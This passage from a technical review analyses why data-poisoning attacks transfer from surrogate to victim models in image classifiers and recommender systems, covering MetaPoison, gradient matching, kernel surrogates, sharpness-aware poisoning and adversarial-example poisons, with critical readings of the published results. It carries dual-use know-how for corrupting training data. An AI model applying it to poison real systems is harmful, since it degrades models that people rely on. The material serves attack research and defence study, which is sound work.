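Here $J$ is the training loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attack computes the attacker's loss at $w_2$ and differentiates back through both steps to find how to change each poison pixel. This is called unrolling the training.

MetaPoison averages the result over 24 surrogates that share an architecture but have trained for between 0 and 23 epochs. After each change to the poison, every surrogate trains for another epoch on clean data. Surrogates that reach the maximum number of epochs restart from new random weights. The poison therefore has to push many different networks towards the mistake, both early and late in training.

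Two steps are very few compared with a full training run. Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps capture most of the useful gradient, while a long simulation fits the poison to one training path. In their tests, one step was too few, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better.

Ensemble size mattered more. Poisons designed on one surrogate were ineffective, and success rose as surrogates were added, levelling off at about 24 surrogates. Restarting surrogates from new random weights gave 60% success, compared with 51% when they kept their original starting weights. If each figure comes from 100 independent victims, that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the evidence that restarting helps is fairly weak.

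The attacker's loss on the surrogates was a poor guide to success on victims. Huang and colleagues use a loss that is negative when the target gets the false label. In one experiment, the average loss over the ensemble fell from about 9 to 4 but never became negative, so two training steps were not enough to change the prediction. The poison works through small effects that accumulate over the victim's training. The loss on the surrogates stopped improving after about 25 updates to the poison, but success on newly trained victims kept rising for up to 200 updates.

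### MetaPoison's transfer results and cost

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded on 40–90% of newly trained victims, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Changing the victim's learning rate or batch size, or adding augmentation, reduced success only somewhat, even though the attacker had not planned for these changes.

Huang and colleagues also tested transfer between three architectures: a six-layer convolutional network, VGG13 and ResNet20. Each ensemble contained only one architecture. Poisons from ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two, so averaging over starts and ages can be enough for good transfer to an unfamiliar architecture. Poisons from VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. In the car experiments, by contrast, VGG11 was the best surrogate. Huang and colleagues suggest that their VGG13 made a poor surrogate because it lacked batch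 normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and may regularize the poison.

Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 15% of the time across 20 victims on Google's Cloud AutoML, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. This is far below the success rate on known architectures.

Geiping and colleagues later estimated that MetaPoison takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. They count three steps per surrogate (two unrolled and one clean), double this for the differentiation, and multiply by 60 updates and 24 surrogates, which gives 8,640. The remaining 253 epochs are pretraining, though their formula gives 276, which would make the total 8,916. Training one victim takes 200 epochs in MetaPoison's experiments, so designing a set of poisons takes as much computation as training about 44 victims. Huang and colleagues report needing only six GPU-hours for 500 poisons,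 because their network and images were small.

Averaging may not be worth the extra computation if the attacker has a better objective. When Geiping and colleagues reran MetaPoison with 24 surrogates, it succeeded 42.5% of the time on ResNet-18 and 35% on a six-layer network. Gradient matching with a single surrogate succeeded more than twice as often on both. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, because its settings were tuned for smaller perturbations combined with a slight change of colour. Still, the result suggests that poisons designed on one network don't always overfit to it. MetaPoison needs an ensemble even to transfer to a new random initialization, but gradient matching doesn't.

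### Averaging over random crops and flips

Gradient matching does need averaging when the victim augments its images. Geiping and colleagues train their victims on CIFAR-10 images that are padded by four pixels on every side, cropped at random to the original size and flipped horizontally half of the time. With 81 possible crop positions and two orientations, each image has 162 versions. A perturbation designed for only one version may not work on the others.

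Geiping and colleagues therefore randomly shift, crop and sometimes flip each poison before every update. Interpolating between pixels makes these changes differentiable, so the attack can compute how to alter the original image. The random changes average over versions of the image without requiring more surrogates. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, with 1% of the data poisoned and a cap of 16/255.

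| Surrogates | Attacker models augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100% |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.5% ± 12.3 |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% ± 6.1 |
| 8 | No | No, as printed | 78.75% ± 11.8 |

Modelling the augmentation recovered most of the lost success. This supports the averaging view because the architecture, the objective and the number of surrogates stayed the same.

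The last row is harder to interpret. If those victims really trained without augmentation, using eight surrogates lowered success from 100% to 78.75%. But the caption describes modelling augmentation as a replacement for the eight-model ensemble, which makes sense only if the victims used augmentation. In that case, the ensemble raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%. This reading also fits MetaPoison's robustness to augmentation it did not model. On either reading, the data don't show that one surrogate with augmentation beats eight without it, since the difference is within the margin of error.

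More surrogates also make the poison harder to optimize. Geiping and colleagues found that larger ensembles benefited from more restarts, which are repeated attempts from different random perturbations. When the amount each pixel can change is capped, a perturbation that works on eight networks may be weaker on each of them than one designed for that network alone.

The attacker also has to guess which transformations the victim will use. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, review evidence that converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs weakens many availability attacks. They also describe ARMOR, a 2025 attack that combines a specially designed surrogate with a strategy for choosing which augmentations to model.

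### Architectures missing from the ensemble

On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the variety of surrogates mattered more than their number. Geiping and colleagues report these success rates for gradient matching, as percentages over 100 trials.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Two of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 |

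A simple model of the poison's input gradient explains this pattern. Suppose the gradient on surrogate $i$ has three components:

$$g_i=c+a_i+r_i.$$

Here $c$ is common to all image networks, $a_i$ is shared by networks with the same architecture, and $r_i$ is specific to one trained network. If the $r_i$ are independent, averaging over four ResNet-18s cuts their variance to a quarter. But it leaves $a_i$ unchanged, because all four surrogates share it. If VGG11's architecture component is very different, adding more ResNet-18s won't reduce that difference.

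MobileNet-V2 gained only a point or two when it joined the ensemble, presumably because ResNet-18 was already a good substitute for it. VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%, but it had joined the ensemble too, so the increase doesn't show that a varied ensemble transfers to architectures outside it. A better test would use an ensemble of several architectures that leaves out VGG11.

The multi-layer polytope attack of Zhu and colleagues used 12 surrogates from four architectures, but its poisons still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which was not one of the four. Variety in the ensemble therefore helps only if it covers the ways the victim differs from any single surrogate.

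Evidence from evasion attacks suggests that adding architectures can help even against victims outside the ensemble. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) increased the number of surrogates to six and then eight, and every attack it compared became more successful on average across 17 networks. One of those attacks always used 28 saved networks in total, spread over more architectures as the number of surrogates grew, so its improvement probably came from the variety of architectures rather than the number of networks.

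Some poisons hardly depend on the choice of surrogate. In the backdoor experiments of *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), using a surrogate with a different architecture or optimizer changed the success rate by at most 3.28%, and by no more than 1% in 18 of 25 settings. An attacker would gain little in these experiments from averaging over many possible victims.

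### Infinitely wide networks as a limiting case

An ensemble samples a few random starts, but for infinitely wide networks there is a formula for the average over all of them. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes a network's prediction for another. For a network $f_w$ with starting weights $w_0$, the kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_wf_{w_0}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_wf_{w_0}(x').$$

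If the two parameter gradients point in similar directions, training on $x$ also changes the prediction for $x'$. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. As the layers get wider, the kernel sums over more weights, so the differences between random starts average out. Each weight also needs to move less, so the gradients hardly change. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) explains that in the infinite-width limit, the kernel depends on the architecture but not on the training data, and stays constant during training.

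With a constant kernel, training has an exact solution. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training images $X$, and $y$ the vector of their labels. If the network minimizes squared error by gradient descent with very small steps of size $\eta$, its errors on the training images after time $t$ are

$$f_t(X)-y=e^{-\eta Kt}\,\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

The exponential shrinks the starting errors towards zero, faster in directions where $K$ is large. The initial predictions $f_0$ still depend on the random start, but they average to zero over all starts. The average prediction for a new image $x$ is therefore

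$$\bar f_t(x)=k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta Kt}\big)\,y,$$

where $k(x,X)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training images. The formula contains no starting weights. They have disappeared from the kernel because of the infinite width, and from the initial predictions because of the averaging.

Suppose there are two training images, labelled +1 and −1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. A new image has kernel values of 0.6 and 0.2 with them, so its average prediction is $0.4(1-e^{-\eta t})$. This is 0.25 when $\eta t=1$ and approaches 0.4 with longer training, so the image is classified as positive. If the attacker alters the training images so that the new image's kernel values become 0.3 and 0.5, the prediction approaches −0.2 and the image is misclassified. The attacker can calculate these predictions without training any network.

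### Transfer from infinitely wide surrogates

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used the formula to design availability attacks. They altered every training image to raise the average network's loss on separate validation images. Their surrogates were an infinitely wide fully connected network and a small convolutional network with infinitely many channels.

The victims were ordinary finite networks. The table gives their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with a perturbation cap of 8/255 and the best training time $t$ for each surrogate. The last column is for DeepConfuse, an earlier attack that trains a second network to produce the perturbations, here with a finite convolutional surrogate.

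| Victim | No poison | Wide fully connected surrogate | Wide convolutional surrogate | DeepConfuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 49.6% | 20.6% | 28.8% | 32.6% |
| Small convolutional network | 78.1% | 36.1% | 40.5% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 39.7% | 33.3% | 41.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.7% | 47.4% | 37.8% | 55.0% |

The poisons transferred to victims very different from either surrogate. But DeepConfuse also did a lot of damage with one finite surrogate, so most of this transfer doesn't require an infinite ensemble. Poisons from the wide convolutional surrogate beat DeepConfuse's by about 4 points on the two simpler victims, 8 on ResNet-18 and 17 on DenseNet-121. The attacks also use different optimization methods, so averaging may not explain all of this advantage.

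The damage was smaller on photographs of two ImageNet classes, bulbuls and jellyfish, where pixel changes were capped at about 25/255. Accuracy for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 fell from above 98% to between 73% and 81%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Two other experiments by Yuan and Wu show that averaging over initializations is not enough. The formula applies to one training time $t$, which the attacker must choose. Poisons designed with the fully connected surrogate for infinitely long training left ResNet-18 at 89.9% accuracy, because real victims stop training much earlier. Shorter times worked better on convolutional victims and longer ones on fully connected victims. MetaPoison avoids this choice by averaging over surrogates at different stages of training.

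The other experiment varied how many images the attacker optimized together. Inverting $K$ takes a lot of computation for a large dataset, so Yuan and Wu divided the images into blocks. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 39.7% with blocks of 4,000 images, but it was 80.3% with blocks of 100 and 89.8% when they optimized each image alone, even though the surrogate represented the same infinite ensemble each time. Poisons made one image at a time did almost nothing to the fully connected victim either, so they were probably too weak to damage any network.

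### Why infinite width might help

Yuan and Wu argue that their surrogate represents many possible victims, since a wide enough network can approximate any function. But this doesn't mean the average wide network, trained on the poisoned data, will make the same predictions as a ResNet-18. The kernel still depends on the architecture, so infinite width removes the effect of random initialization but doesn't average over architectures.

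Their other explanation is that the loss changes more smoothly with the training images when the surrogate is wider, so gradient steps lead to poisons that are less specific to one network. They measured the curvature of this loss for finite networks and found that it was more evenly spread as width increased, which they interpret as a smoother surface. This resembles Demontis and colleagues' argument for smooth surrogates. A wider network provides both smoothness and averaging, so the experiments can't separate their effects. If smoothness explains the transfer, an attacker might get much of the benefit with less computation by looking for flat regions of the loss around one surrogate's weights.

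Yuan and Wu also tested poisons from a five-layer surrogate on infinitely wide victims with 30 different depths. The poisons generally worked well, especially when surrogate and victim had similar training times. This is evidence of transfer across depths, but only between networks whose kernels stay fixed.

### Finite networks learn new features

A network with a fixed kernel behaves like a linear classifier on a frozen feature extractor, where an image's features are the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters at the start of training. The kernel measures how similar two images are, so that similarity stays the same throughout training. The kernel of a finite network does change during training, and *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* studies how. The earlier feature-collision experiments show why this matters for poisoning.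 When the victim trained all its layers, it learned to separate the poison from the target again, which a network with a fixed kernel could not do in the same way.

In Yuan and Wu's comparison, a finite fully connected network followed the formula's predictions closely, even on poisoned data. They attribute the remaining gap to the network's finite width. They don't make the same comparison for ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121, where the approximation is more doubtful, so their attack's success on these networks doesn't show that the kernel describes how the networks learn. The poisons may take effect early in training, before the features have changed much, which would fit the success of short training times on convolutional victims. Or the poisons may contain patterns so easy to learn that the surrogate doesn't need to resemble the victim closely.

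More recent comparisons also cast doubt on the value of infinite width. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Yuan and Wu's attack reduced its accuracy to 55.3%, DeepConfuse to 40.2%, and an attack that minimizes the training loss of one finite surrogate to 30.8%. An attack that maximizes the loss of a fixed surrogate was weaker, leaving accuracy at 76.6%. In the original experiments, Yuan and Wu's attack had done better than DeepConfuse, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong warn that such comparisons depend heavily on the dataset and the victim's architecture.

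Kernel poisons are also slow to make. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a comparison in which making them took 5.2 hours, against about half an hour for the loss-maximizing attack. They suggest using checkpoints to improve transfer, which are copies of a network saved at different points in its training. Because their behaviour varies, checkpoints can replace an ensemble of different architectures without the need to train each one separately.

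## The view that transfer depends on flat regions of the attack loss

A retrained victim won't end up with exactly the surrogate's weights. On the flatness view, a poison transfers when the attack loss stays low throughout a region around the surrogate's solution, because the victim's weights can then be elsewhere in that region and still produce the error the attacker intended.

### The worst-case objective

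He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, start from the set of all models that fit the poisoned training data well. Ideally, the attacker would find the model in this set on which the poison works worst, and improve the poison against that model. Searching the whole set is infeasible, so their method, SAPA, searches only a small region around one surrogate:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}\ A(w^{*}+v),\qquad\text{where } w^{*}\text{ minimizes the training loss on the poisoned data.}$$

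Here $A$ is the attacker's loss, and $v$ is a change to the surrogate's weights with a total length of at most $\rho$, which He and colleagues set to 0.05. As in the evasion derivation, the worst small change points along the gradient, which here is the gradient $a$ of $A$ with respect to the weights:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert},\qquad \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}A(w^{*}+v)\approx A(w^{*})+\rho\,\lVert a\rVert.$$

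(The published formula multiplies by the gradient's length instead of dividing by it, which would break the limit on $v$.) Suppose poison P gives a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, while poison Q gives a loss of 0.4 and a gradient of length 4. With $\rho=0.05$, the worst-case losses are 1.1 for P and 0.6 for Q, so the attacker should choose Q even though P works better on the surrogate.

This one-step calculation comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that moves the weights a short way in the direction that most raises the training loss, then trains with the gradient computed there. For targeted attacks, He and colleagues add the step to gradient matching by crafting poisons to match the gradient of the mislabelled target at $\hat w+\hat v$ instead of at the surrogate's own weights $\hat w$.

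In this procedure, unlike in the objective, the surrogate learns from clean data, and SAPA perturbs its weights only once, before optimizing the poisons. At fixed weights, the attack loss depends on the target and the false label but not on the poisons, so the poisons can only lead the victim's training towards a flatter part of the loss surface, not flatten the surface itself. The attack loss does look smoother with SAPA in plots by He and colleagues, but a plot shows only a few of the millions of directions in which the weights could move.

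### Three meanings of smoothness

Researchers use "smooth" for several properties that affect transfer differently. Demontis and colleagues measure two of them with $S$ and $V$, and SAPA relies on a third.

| Property | What varies | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Small victim input gradient ($S$) | The poison point | Harmful, because moving the poison has little effect on the victim |
| Low surrogate loss variance ($V$) | The data used to train the surrogate | Helpful, because the result on one surrogate is typical |
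| Low sharpness of the attack loss | The model's weights | Helpful, if the flatness view is right |

$V$ compares surrogates that training produces, while sharpness depends on the worst nearby weights, which training may never reach. A poison could therefore have a low $V$ but high sharpness.

A flat attack loss is also different from a flat training loss. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, compared a clean ResNet-18 with one poisoned by SAPA's backdoor attack. On clean training data, the poisoned network's loss was about 4.6 times as sharp. An ordinary backdoor barely changed a ResNet-18's sharpness. Each comparison used only one pair of networks, but the SAPA result shows that the attack doesn't have to produce a model with a flat training loss.

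### Results on CIFAR-10

He et al. designed their poisons on ResNet-18. The table gives success rates in percent for targeted attacks with 1% of the data poisoned. Every victim model was trained from scratch except the vision transformer, an attention-based network, which was pretrained.

| Victim | Perturbation cap | Gradient matching | With SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 35.4 | 48.4 |
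| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 30.1 | 34.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 16/255 | 68.5 | 75.2 |
| VGG11 | 16/255 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
| Vision transformer | 16/255 | 36.2 | 41.5 |

At 8/255, the gain is about three standard errors on ResNet-18 but less than one on ResNet-50. The gains at 16/255 would probably not be convincing individually either. Still, SAPA improved on gradient matching in every setting He and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-100, for example, it raised success on ResNet-18 at 8/255 from 62.1% to 86.8%.

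Gradient matching did worse here than in Geiping and colleagues' experiments, which He and colleagues attribute to training victims for 160 epochs instead of 40. Poisons seem to lose some of their effect as training continues.

Success also depended on the size of the weight change. It peaked at 82.1% with a radius of 0.1 and fell to 69.3% with a radius of 0.5, which is worse than gradient matching without SAPA. A very large change probably produces a network that no longer fits the training data, so the network isn't a plausible victim.

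Averaging over surrogates still helps SAPA. An ensemble of eight raised its success rate from 80.0% to 87.1%, although designing the poisons took ten times as long. Searching near one surrogate evidently misses some of the variation among victims.

### Victims trained with SAM or Mix-Up

One way to test whether flatness matters is to train the victim with SAM, which seeks flat solutions. Doing so made almost no difference to targeted attacks. Gradient matching succeeded 74.3% of the time against these victims, and SAPA raised this to 80.7%, both close to the figures for ordinary training.

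SAM made more difference to an availability attack called error minimization, which alters every training image to make its label very easy to fit. Under this attack, victim models reached 21.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 28.9% with SAM. With SAPA added to the attack, these figures fell to 10.9% and 11.3%, so training with SAM no longer helped.

This is some of the best evidence for the flatness view. In error minimization, the attacker tries to lower the training loss on the altered images, which is the same loss that SAM is meant to keep flat. A victim trained with SAM may therefore avoid solutions that exploit the alterations only at very precise weights. SAPA computes the alterations using perturbed weights, so they probably remain easy to exploit when the weights change. In a targeted attack, the loss on the target is separate from the training loss, so SAM does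 not necessarily affect it.

Mix-Up weakened the attacks more. It trains the victim on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Targeted success fell to 58.4% for gradient matching and 65.5% with SAPA. For error minimization, Mix-Up victims reached 40.8% accuracy, or 36.7% with SAPA. He and colleagues suggest that Mix-Up changes the training data too drastically for the poisons to keep their full effect. A blend with 70% of a poisoned image, for example, contains only 70% of its perturbation, and SAPA optimizes poisons to withstand changes in the model's weights rather than changes to the images.

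### Retrained networks are far apart

SAPA's radius is tiny compared with the distance between separately trained networks. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained ten ResNet-18s on the same altered images, with different starting weights, data orders and augmentation. The differences between corresponding weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. With about 11 million weights, two networks are roughly $0.01\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 33$ apart, more than 600 times SAPA's radius. So even a victim with the same architecture is very unlikely to have weights in the region SAPA considers.

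The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because SAPA moves the weights in the worst direction. Under the straight-line approximation, a random change with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight typically changes the attack loss by about $0.01\lVert a\rVert$. SAPA's much shorter step raises it by $0.05\lVert a\rVert$, so SAPA may be the harder test. But the approximation is doubtful over a distance of 33, and the differences between training runs aren't random. The distance may also exaggerate how different the networks are, since reordering a network's neurons moves its weights without changing its predictions.

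Wang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that a poison can transfer even if the attack loss isn't flat in every direction. They took a network trained with error-minimizing images and fine-tuned it on clean ones, limiting how far the weights could move. Within a distance of 2, its accuracy rose from below 15% to nearly 60%. So a mostly recovered network lies much closer to the poisoned one than a typical retrained victim does. Yet retrained victims usually end up poisoned, presumably because training on the altered images doesn't push the weights towards recovery.

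If so, the attack loss matters mainly in the directions that training takes. Wang and colleagues design their own poisons by averaging over random weight changes instead of searching for the worst change. With these poisons, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 10.7% to 13.0%. They also calculate an upper limit on accuracy that holds with high probability for networks with weights drawn at random around a surrogate's. But training doesn't draw weights from that distribution, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to a retrained victim.

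### Why flatness might help on another architecture

The idea of nearby weights doesn't apply across architectures, because changing a ResNet-18's weights can't turn it into a VGG11. He et al. acknowledge that their search doesn't explicitly account for different architectures, but point to their experiments as evidence that it helps anyway.

Those experiments show that SAPA makes poisons stronger, even on unfamiliar architectures, but not that it makes them less dependent on the surrogate's architecture. At 16/255, poisons succeeded on MobileNet-V2 about 94% as often as on ResNet-18, both with and without SAPA. The ratio for VGG11 was 59% in both cases, and the ratio for the vision transformer rose only from 50% to 52% with SAPA. At 8/255, the ratio for ResNet-50 fell from 85% to 72% with SAPA.

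A simpler explanation for these modest gains is that SAPA moves the surrogate to weights where the target is harder to misclassify, and poisons designed against those weights may work better on any network. Comparing SAPA with a random weight change of the same length would help test whether the worst direction matters.

The error-minimization results are better evidence that the benefit extends across architectures. SAPA lowered VGG11's accuracy from 35.3% to 20.2%, a larger drop than on ResNet-18, although ResNet-18's accuracy was already close to the 10% expected from guessing. The vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 40.6% to 36.5%.

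Flatness in weight space could plausibly bring some benefit because networks with different architectures still receive the same pixels, and a change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect on later layers as a change to the image. A poison that survives many weight changes may therefore depend less on exact pixel values. *LGV* (2022), a study of evasion attacks, supports this link. It uses surrogates whose weights are collected while training a network further at a high learning rate. It concludes that flatness in weight space produces adversarial images in flatter regions of the loss, and that these images tolerate a greater mismatch between surrogate and victim.

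Other papers on evasion make more cautious claims. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) finds that flatness improves transfer but acknowledges that the theory behind this is underexplored. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) argues that flatness helps if the attacker also controls the difference between surrogate and victim, so it combines flatness with a varied set of surrogates. This fits the finding that SAPA succeeded more often with an ensemble.

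### Sharpness depends on the scale of the weights

A long-standing objection is that sharpness can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that rewriting a network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp or flat without changing the function. For example, in a network that multiplies a positive input by $a$ and then by $b$, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs. But for an input of 1, the output's gradient with respect to the weights has length 1.4 with the first pair and 10 with the second. A small weight change of fixed length can therefore change the output about seven times as much with the second pair.

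One remedy, which Tan and colleagues use, is to limit each weight's change in proportion to its size, so that the two versions have the same sharpness. SAPA uses the ordinary definition of sharpness, and He and colleagues leave alternatives to future work. The objection matters less when comparing poisons at the same surrogate weights, where the scale is fixed, than when comparing a ResNet-18 with a VGG11.

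Correcting for scale doesn't settle whether SAM works by finding flat solutions. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured sharpness in ways designed to be unaffected by rescaling. Networks trained with SAM, augmentation or a weight penalty often had sharper minima than unregularized ones, yet performed better on new data. These results concern the training loss rather than the attack loss, so they don't refute the flatness view of poisoning. But SAPA borrows SAM's step, so its success is only weak evidence that flatness causes transfer.

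### Recommender systems

The clearest gains on unfamiliar models come from recommender systems. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who create fake users to promote chosen items. Its method, SharpAP, uses the same worst-case step as SAPA but retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data before each update, as the objective requires. The main tests used one fake user for every 100 real ones.

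The table shows the percentage of users in a film-rating dataset whose top 20 recommendations included at least one of five promoted films. The surrogate was WRMF, which gives each user and item a vector and predicts preferences from the vectors' dot products. RevAdv is an existing gradient-based attack.

| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
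| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

SharpAP increased the attack's effect, measured in percentage points above the unattacked level, from 1.29 to 1.69 on WRMF, from 0.39 to 1.40 on BPR, and from 0.74 to 2.25 on LightGCN. It helped most on models other than the surrogate, unlike SAPA in its targeted attacks on images, so a general increase in attack strength explains this result less well than it explains SAPA's.

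Xie and colleagues also prove a bound. If the victim's weights $w_v$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the surrogate's weights $w^{*}$, and the gradient of the attack loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, then

$$A(w_v)\le A(w^{*})+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla A(w^{*})\rVert+\frac{L\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

SharpAP approximately minimizes the first two terms on the right. The bound requires the surrogate and victim to have comparable weights. This is more plausible here than for image classifiers because these recommenders all learn vectors for the same users and items. Xie and colleagues assume that training on the same data also keeps the vectors close. But rotating all the vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two models whose vectors are far apart could make identical recommendations. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the bound that SharpAP improves transfer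 between recommenders.

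## The view that poisons carry non-robust features every model learns

On the flatness view, a poison transfers because it tolerates differences between the surrogate's weights and the victim's. Another possible explanation is that the two networks rely on the same patterns in images, even if their weights are very different, because they learned from similar data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to explain evasion attacks. It argues that the altered inputs these attacks produce, called adversarial examples, can fool many models because the alterations contain faint patterns that all those models have learned. If so, the same patterns should affect almost any victim when an attacker puts them in its training data.

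### Predictive patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

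A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose 1,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, are each 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of dogs and 0.01 darker in pictures of cats. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes this difference too faint for people to see. Averaging the pixels shrinks the noise to about 0.003, so the average identifies the class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can make the average indicate the wrong class by changing each pixel by 0.02, or about 5/255.

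Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Networks trained on separate samples of similar images are therefore likely to learn many of the same non-robust features.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a normally trained ResNet-50 assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might carry a faint "cat" pattern and the label "cat". The changes averaged roughly 2/255 per colour value, so the labels looked wrong to a person.

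New networks trained on these images still classified clean ones surprisingly well. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% when the new labels were random and 43.7% when each label shifted to the next class in the list. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed shift is the harder test. All the dogs get the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible content would give that label to clean dogs too and score close to zero. With random classes, robust features can help a little. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint ones in the alterations could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points on ImageNet.

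Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. Architectures that did better on clean images after this training were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This links transfer to the ability to learn the surrogate's non-robust features, although five architectures are few, and both measures might reflect some other similarity to the ResNet-50.

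### Adversarial examples as training data

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that the relabelling experiment implies a poisoning attack. The attacker keeps the altered images but restores their original labels. A dog with a cat pattern is labelled "dog", so the victim learns to associate the cat pattern with dogs. Clean cats also carry that pattern, so the victim classifies them as dogs. Renaming the classes doesn't affect how a network learns, so the 43.7% from the relabelling experiment should also be the share of clean images that get the shifted label.

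Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, developed this into an availability attack. They trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on clean data, fixed its weights, and ran an evasion attack on every training image without changing the labels. This avoids the nested training problem. A newly trained ResNet-18 victim reached only 6.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, below the 10% expected from guessing. Victim accuracy was 53.7% under an attack based on gradient matching and 31.1% under DeepConfuse. When *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reran the attack by Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, victim accuracy was 8.2%.

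The victims learned to classify the poisoned images almost perfectly but got only about 6% of the clean originals right. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed dog images towards the cat class, victims classified clean cats as dogs, and their other confusions also followed the surrogate's.

Fowl and colleagues also repeated the relabelling test. Giving each poisoned image the class the surrogate predicted for it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy to 79%. Some of that recovery may come from the labels alone, since they contain information about the surrogate's decision boundaries. As a control, they used the CIFAR-10 surrogate to label photographs of house numbers, and a ResNet-18 trained on those reached 30% on CIFAR-10, well above guessing but far below 79%. In another test, they pushed all the images of each class towards one other class, relabelled them to match, and removed every picture of a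 cat. The network could still recognize clean cats, although the cat pattern had appeared in training only on pictures of one other class.

The explanation is incomplete because visible content still predicts the correct labels in the poisoned data, so a victim could in principle ignore the faint patterns. Whether it ignores them seems to depend on how strong the patterns are. Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with ten gradient steps and a cap of 8/255. The new network followed the visible content on 40.4% of clean images and the faint patterns on 23.7%. By the renaming argument, poisons made this way would leave a victim with about 40% accuracy. Fowl and colleagues used up to 250 steps, and going from 50 steps to 250 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 16.5% to 6.25%.

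### Class-targeted and untargeted poisons

Fowl and colleagues made their poisons in two ways. The untargeted version raises the surrogate's loss on the correct label, and the image can move towards any other class. The class-targeted version pushes all images of one class towards the same chosen class. Despite its name, it is still an availability attack. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, with a ResNet-18 surrogate throughout.

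| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.2 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 53.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 34.0 |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 20.9 | 20.5 |
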